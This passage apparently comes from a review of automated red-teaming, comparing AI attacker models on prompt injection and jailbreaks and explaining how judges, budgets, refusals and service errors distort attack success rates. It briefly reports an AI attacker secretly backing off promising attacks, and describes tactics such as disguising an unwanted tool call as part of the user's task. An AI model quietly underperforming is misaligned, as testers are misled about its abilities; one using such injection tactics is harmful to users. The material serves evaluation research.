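| Kimi K3 | 91% | 3.3% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 3.1% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97% | 13% | 87.4% |

The researchers conclude that skill at prompt injection goes along with skill in other areas of cybersecurity. The attackers rank in nearly the same order in all three columns, but the evidence is weak because there are only five of them and Argon's results account for much of the pattern. GLM-5.3 scored 22 points more than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench but was no better as an attacker. Small differences in success rate may also be noise, since Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate against Gemini 3.6 Flash is 89% in one table and 83% in the other.

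The attack records are more informative about how Argon succeeded. Once its agents had tried the stored strategies, they checked the list of best drafts more often than weaker models did and focused on the promising ones sooner. They were also better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task, and at rewording a message so that it didn't make the target suspicious. A test of factual knowledge doesn't directly measure any of these three skills. The first is using feedback, and the other two depend on understanding how the target will interpret a message.

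The choice of attacker also affected how much the stored strategies helped. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, the researchers compared a fixed collection of strategies, an empty one, and one that started empty but grew after each successful attack.

| Attacker | No stored strategies | Fixed collection | Collection that grows during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
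| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

The fixed collection of strategies tripled the weaker attacker's success rate but made almost no difference to Argon, apparently because Argon could find such strategies itself. Reasoning models in the J2 experiments similarly depended less on human strategies. Argon did gain a lot from strategies it had just found against the same target. Its lead over the weaker attacker was 56 points without stored strategies and 39 with the fixed collection, so the measured gap between attackers depends partly on how much help they get.

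Extra information about the target can partly make up for an attacker's lower ability. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could read the target's private reasoning, its success rate rose from 27% to 39% against a copy of itself and from 0% to 8% against Argon. Argon still did better against both targets without seeing their reasoning.

The attack method and the setting matter as well. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker and Gemini 3.6 Flash as the target, an existing attack called mini-goat succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, an older public benchmark. A version of the swarm succeeded in 6 of the 80 within 25 queries. Both rates are far below the 89.4% in the table, but this test had Google's separate defences on, used different scenarios and allowed the attacker fewer queries. Changing the attacker model would probably have changed these rates too. A success rate from one set-up is therefore weak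 evidence of how the same attacker would perform in another.

Human attacks now seem to be getting less effective, as the capability-gap study predicted. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from GraySwan Arena, a public red-teaming contest, succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, people working directly on the new models might find other attacks that work.

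### Whether good attackers are easy targets

Besides the self-attacks described earlier, Kour and colleagues had the four models, all from 2023, attack one another, with the goal hidden from the start. The best attackers were the easiest to attack, contrary to what we would expect if ability made a model both a better attacker and a more robust target. The table shows the highest harmfulness score in each conversation, on a scale of 1 to 5, averaged across conversations.

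| Attacker | Against Llama 2 13B | Against Llama 2 70B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo | Against Mixtral 8x7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.64 | 1.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1.89 | 1.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.92 | 1.49 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.35 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Average | 1.26 | 1.39 | 1.54 | 2.02 | |

Mixtral was the best attacker against every target and the easiest target for every attacker. Llama 2 13B was the weakest attacker on average and the most robust target. To measure the link between attacking strength and vulnerability, the researchers ranked the four models on each and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five of the six pairs were in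 the same order in both rankings, so tau was (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

With only four models, a tau of at least 0.67 would occur by chance one time in six, so this correlation is weak evidence. The averages also include each model's attacks on itself, and Mixtral's score of 2.64 against its own copy raises its averages as both attacker and target. Without the self-attacks, the two rankings stay the same, but Mixtral's average as an attacker falls from 1.84 to 1.57, barely above Llama 2 70B's 1.53.

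Kour and colleagues suggest that Mixtral was easy to attack because it had little safety training. That could also have made it a more willing attacker, since a model that rarely refuses is likely both to write attacks and to answer them. In that case, the correlation comes mainly from differences in refusal training and is weak evidence about skill.

The Google DeepMind results don't show the same link. Gemini 4 Argon was the best attacker and by far the most robust target, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of the weaker attackers and one of the easiest targets. Resistance to prompt injection and refusal of harmful requests are different skills, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But testers can't infer how well a model attacks from how well it resists attacks, or the reverse.

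A model also doesn't seem to have a special advantage when attacking copies of itself. Kour and colleagues found too little evidence of one. In the newer study, Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly less successful against itself (18%) than Gemini 3.6 Flash was against Gemini 3.7 Flash (21%).

### Willingness and ability

An attacker's overall success rate is the product of two rates:

ASR = w × s.

An attacker's measured success rate depends on the share of goals for which it makes a real attempt and on how often those attempts succeed. Llama 3.3 70B produced a usable attack for at most 21% of the goals in ATTCK-R, so its measured success rate couldn't have been above 21% even if all of these attacks had worked. A much weaker model that attempts every goal and succeeds on 30% of them would look like the better attacker.

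Once an attacker attempts nearly every goal, removing its remaining refusals has little effect. For example, Halloran edited Llama 3.1 8B in a way that removed most of its refusals of direct requests, but its success as an attacker rose by only 3.4 points. Ability probably matters more after that. In the capability-gap study, success rates varied widely even though all the attackers were unlocked.

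The division into w and s is a simplification, because an attacker can also be partly willing. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was used as a J2 attacker, its output included the observation that it had been backing off whenever a conversation became promising. Those conversations would count as real attempts and lower s, so reluctance would be mistaken for a lack of skill. A tester can estimate w by counting refusals and empty attacks in the logs, but would have to read the conversations to find this kind of restraint.

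None of the studies discussed here varies helpful-only training while holding ability fixed. Halloran's edits come closest because they barely changed general ability, but they removed refusals from finished models. A helpful-only model never received most of the usual refusal training, and its extra practice at answering borderline requests might make it a better attacker in ways that an edit can't. Panfilov and colleagues unlocked every attacker, so their results are about ability. Kurakin and colleagues describe none of their attackers as helpful-only. Kritz and colleagues had to leave GOAT out of their comparison because they had no access to Meta's private attacker.

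To fill this gap, a developer could train two assistants from one pretrained model on the same helpfulness data and add refusal training to only one. If the two scored similarly on tests of ability and instruction following, the developer could then give them the same red-team instructions and targets and measure w and s for each. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep helpful-only versions of their models, so they are well placed to run this test.

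## What a measured success rate says about the target

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attacker, the judge and the number of attempts as well as the target, though papers usually present it as a fact about the target. Suppose an attacker is given 100 goals, declines 40, makes a real attempt at the other 60 and succeeds on 30. The recorded ASR is 30%, although the target failed in 50% of the real attempts.

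A willing attacker of the same skill might have succeeded on none or all of the 40 declined goals, so its ASR could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A tester who estimates it at 50% assumes that the declined goals are about as hard as the rest. That is doubtful because an attacker with refusal training probably declines the most dangerous goals, and the target's developer probably worked hardest to defend against those.

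Refusals by the attacker can also make the target seem to have improved. If one version of the attacker declines 10% of the goals and the next declines 40%, and both succeed on half of the goals they attempt, the recorded ASR falls from 45% to 30% with no change in the target.

The table adds the judge and the budget to the same invented target, which gives in to half of all real attempts.

| Attacker | Attempts per goal | Judge | Recorded ASR |
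|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts every goal | 1 | Accurate | 50% |
| Declines 40% of goals | 1 | Accurate | 30% |
| Declines 40% of goals | 1 | Misses one success in five | 24% |
| Declines 40% of goals | 1 | Counts one failure in ten as a success | 37% |
| Attempts every goal | 2, independent | Accurate | 75% |

### What a low rate leaves open

A low success rate shows that one attacker rarely succeeded within its budget. A better attacker, or the same one with more attempts, may still succeed. For example, Gemini 4 Argon withstood attacks from the three Flash models but not from a copy of itself.

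Even for a single attacker, a short list of goals leaves a lot to chance. If every attack on n goals fails, the highest true success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an attacker fails on all n goals, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. That limit is 3% for 100 goals but 45% for five. The version of GOAT in garak picks five goals by default, so a run with no successes at the default settings is weak evidence that the target is safe.

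Larger tests are noisy too. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate that if attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%. They acknowledge that a small test can be enough when the difference between two methods is large. These intervals cover only the random variation from testing one attacker on similar goals, not the chance that someone will find a better attack.

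Software settings can also hide successes. garak can request several replies to each message, and by default it ends the attack as soon as one of them is a jailbreak. If a tester instead lets it continue until every branch of the conversation has ended, the scoring judge checks only the final turn and misses any jailbreak that occurred earlier on just one branch. The garak documentation warns about this.

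The success rate also depends on how the target is configured. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the attack that searches for strings of tokens, against Llama 3.1 8B in several reasonable configurations. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the numerical precision of the weights and the template that formats the conversation. Without a system prompt, it was 47%. Panfilov and colleagues gave all their targets Llama 2's system prompt so that every model had the same baseline safety instructions. Their rates therefore apply to the models with that prompt and could differ in ordinary use.

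### Judges that guide and judges that score

Panfilov and colleagues tested how much the judge that guides an attack matters. They ran PAIR with different guiding judges for each of two attackers, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, and scored all the results with the same HarmBench judge.

ASR@25 stayed nearly constant, while ASR@1 rose with the guiding judge's ability. ASR@1 here refers to the message the guiding judge ranked highest, which isn't necessarily the attacker's first. So a better judge was better at picking the attacker's best message, but didn't lead the attacker to write better ones. The researchers conclude that testers don't need an expensive closed model inside the attack, because they can score all the attempts afterwards. Both attackers were fairly weak, though, and a stronger one might make more use of good feedback.

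Changing the scoring judge can have a much larger effect. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) sent attacks from 25 garak categories to three targets, including GPT-5 mini, and had two judges score the same replies. One was garak's default for the category, usually a program that searches for fixed words or patterns. The other was Grok 4.1 with general instructions for recognising a successful attack.

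The judges disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the replies in six. To find out which judge was right, the researchers had GPT-5.2 check the replies in those 22 categories without showing it either judge's verdict. The table shows how often each judge agreed with GPT-5.2 overall and in five of the categories, using garak's category names.

| Category | garak's default judge | Grok 4.1 |
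|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| DAN | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| All 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

Grok 4.1 did better overall, but the default judge did better in four categories. Accuracy was highest, at 89.9%, when the researchers replaced the default judge in only 17 categories. GPT-5.2 is an imperfect reference. It agreed with a human annotator, the paper's first author, on 93% of 200 replies, and most of its errors were failed attacks that it counted as successes. It may also share some of Grok's tendencies, since both are language models.

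Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of judge can change a reported ASR by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This is a worst case because they derive it from how often Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagree, and disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. For example, a judge that wrongly accepts ten failures and wrongly rejects ten successes makes 20 mistakes but still produces the correct ASR.

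Language-model judges also disagree. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million replies and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular targets. A defence that changes the style of a target's replies could therefore lower the target's ASR with one judge without making the target safer.

A judge's false positives add up over many attempts. Suppose a target never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. Ten five-turn GOAT conversations produce 50 replies per goal. If the judge's errors were independent, the chance of at least one flag per goal would be 1 − 0.99^50, so this perfectly safe target would have an ASR@10 of about 39%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar replies and the errors would cluster on certain goals. Beyer and colleagues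 recommend manually checking about 100 replies for each new attack or defence, and accounting for the judge's false positives when an attack has many attempts.

Garak's developers advise against using one model in several roles, because a model judging its own output may miss successful attacks. They don't explain why, but a model that doesn't treat an answer as harmful when giving it may also fail to flag it when judging. Models can also overcount successes, as the J2 attackers did. Keeping the scoring judge separate from the other models probably matters most. Panfilov and colleagues let each attacker serve as its own guiding judge, but this couldn't directly inflate their results because a different model did the scoring.

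### Attacks that break the rules of the test

A high success rate can also come from attacks that no real attacker could carry out. Suppose a coding agent reads a web page that a stranger controls. A realistic attacker can change the page, but not the file where the user keeps standing instructions for the agent. If the test let the attacker edit that file, the agent would rightly follow the new instructions.

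Wallace and colleagues therefore barred GPT-Red from editing such files, and their automatic checks could also reject attacks that were too long. If GPT-Red replaced an image, the new image had to preserve the facts the target needed for the user's task. Otherwise GPT-Red could have made the task impossible, and the target's failure would not have been evidence about its resistance to injections. The rule against jailbreaks that already contain the harmful material has a similar purpose.

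Public software can also produce invalid attacks. According to Beyer and colleagues, even widely used implementations of GCG often fail to exclude special tokens, such as those that mark a change of speaker. A user typing into a chat window can't normally enter these tokens, so an attack that needs them wouldn't work there.

A success rate may overstate the danger to users even when the attacks are valid. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against models without the additional protections used in its products. Wallace and colleagues point out that this inflates the success rate compared with what a real attacker would achieve. Leaving out the protections is reasonable for testing the model itself, but the resulting rate is a poor estimate of how often attacks on the product would work.

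### Variation between runs and service errors

The same attacker can succeed on one run and fail on the next. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) measured this variation with four models from 2024 and 2025. Each model made 100 attacks on a server running three deliberately vulnerable services, with the same instructions and at most 25 steps per run. The server's replies weren't randomly sampled, as a language model's are, so most of the variation came from the attacking models and the services that hosted them.

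| Attacker | Runs that broke into all three services | Most common cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | Gave up within three steps (8 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | The provider's servers were overloaded (39 runs) |
| GPT-4o mini | 56 | Ran out of steps (23 runs) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | Declared the job finished too early (52 runs) |

Earlier studies of this kind typically ran each model between one and ten times. If Gemini succeeds 85% of the time and GPT-4o mini 56%, a single run of each would put Gemini ahead in only 37% of comparisons (0.85 × 0.44). In the rest, the two would tie or GPT-4o mini would come out ahead. Even with 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for a rate near 50% extends about ten percentage points either way.

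A tester can easily mistake a technical fault for a refusal, as happened with Claude. Of the 1,135 requests to Claude, 91 returned an error because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. Erdem's program recorded these errors as refusals, and an early draft of the paper gave Claude a refusal rate of 42%. When Erdem checked the logs, he found the same error message in all 91 entries. The errors had come back in about half a second, while real answers took at least two. A search for common refusal phrases in Claude's logs found none.

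The errors affected 42 runs, three of which still succeeded. Each of the other 58 runs broke into all three services. The recorded success rate of 61% therefore reflects the state of Anthropic's servers that night more than Claude's skill. Claude broke into the web shop, one of the three services, in 84% of the first 50 runs but only 54% of the last 50, when the overload was worse. Claude's results also aren't directly comparable with the others, because the program accidentally ran it at a higher temperature.

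A service error from the attacker's provider looks like a refusal by the attacker, while one from the target's provider looks like successful resistance. The GPT-5 requests that returned errors in the Jailbreak-Zero study may be errors of the second kind, unless a safety filter deliberately blocked them. A tester should log errors separately and repeat those requests before calculating the ASR.

### Private attackers

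Other researchers can't check a success rate without the attacker, which is why Kritz and colleagues had to leave GOAT out of their HarmBench comparison. If they had used GOAT's instructions with another attacker, they would have tested a different system.

For several of the other methods, Kritz and colleagues used published rates or results that the original researchers shared with them. The published result for best-of-N jailbreaking allowed up to 100,000 attempts per goal, whereas a J2 attacker had at most 90 conversations. They caution against treating these results as scores to beat and consider the comparison among J2 attackers more important, since those attackers all went through the same procedure.

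Keeping a helpful-only attacker private limits misuse, as with the J2 persuasion prompts. Its owner can still run the same version against each new target and rule out the attacker as the cause of any change in the success rate. Outsiders have to trust the result unless the owner tests their models for them or publishes the attacker's messages.

### A fixed set of prompts

Publishing the messages makes it possible to give every target exactly the same test. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, propose a way of building such a test, which they call JBDistill. (They are a different group from the one behind MT-JailBench.) It works in three steps:

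1. Run several existing attack methods on 200 HarmBench goals against four small open models.
2. Pool all the prompts and check how many of the four models each one breaks.
3. Select 500 of the most effective prompts as the benchmark.

The researchers then tried the benchmark on ten models they hadn't used to build it, some of them larger or newer. On average, 81.8% of its prompts worked, compared with 53.1% for prompts chosen at random from the same pool and 18.4% for the plain HarmBench requests. These figures are shares of prompts, so they aren't directly comparable with an ASR that counts goals.

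The 500 most effective prompts covered only 77.5% of the goals. They were also less useful for comparing models, since a prompt that breaks nearly every model does little to distinguish them. When the researchers instead selected the best prompts for each goal in turn, the benchmark covered every goal. The average success rate fell to 73.3%, but the share of model pairs with clearly different rates rose from 71.1% to 84.4%.

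A fixed set removes several sources of error because every target gets the same messages and the same number of attempts, and no attacker can refuse during the test. An attacker that refuses a goal while the researchers are collecting prompts may still leave that goal uncovered. The rankings are fairly stable. Zhang and colleagues built a second benchmark that shared no prompts with the first, and it put 41 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order.

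The main drawback of a fixed set of prompts is that the attack no longer adapts to the target. If a target refuses the first prompt, the wording of the refusal can't be used to improve the second. The multi-turn version of JBDistill even includes replies from the small models used to build it, so the target has to continue a conversation whose earlier replies it didn't write.

A low score on a fixed set may therefore mean only that the target resists known attacks. In the Google DeepMind study, attacks reused from a public contest almost never worked on recent Gemini models, while adaptive attacks, tested in different scenarios, often did. Developers can also train a model on published prompts, deliberately or by accident. Zhang and colleagues suggest regularly rebuilding the set with new models and attacks, and stress that the set doesn't replace red teaming.

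Stored attacks are better suited to tracking progress than an adaptive attacker is. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on older OpenAI models, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. A developer could use a fixed set of attacks to compare versions and an adaptive attacker to look for weaknesses that the set misses.

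### What to report

Readers need the following information to judge how much of a success rate is due to the target:

- The attacker model, its exact version and its settings. Erdem's program ran Claude at the wrong temperature because the request didn't specify one.
- How the attacker's developers or the testers dealt with refusals, whether by helpful-only training, fine-tuning, editing the weights or persuasion. Each can affect the attacker's skill as well as its willingness.
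- The full red-team instructions, or a clear statement of which parts are private and why.
- The budget, including the number of attempts per goal, turns per attempt and queries to the target, and any feedback the attacker received. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks either at the same budget or at the same success rate.
- The judge's model, version and instructions, whether it also guided the attack, and the results of a manual check. Beyer and colleagues also recommend reporting results from more than one judge.
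- The attacker's refusal rate, with open refusals, empty attacks and service errors counted separately.

In the example at the start of this section, the tester would report an ASR of 30% on all 100 goals and 50% on the 60 that the attacker attempted, and would list the 40 goals the attacker declined.
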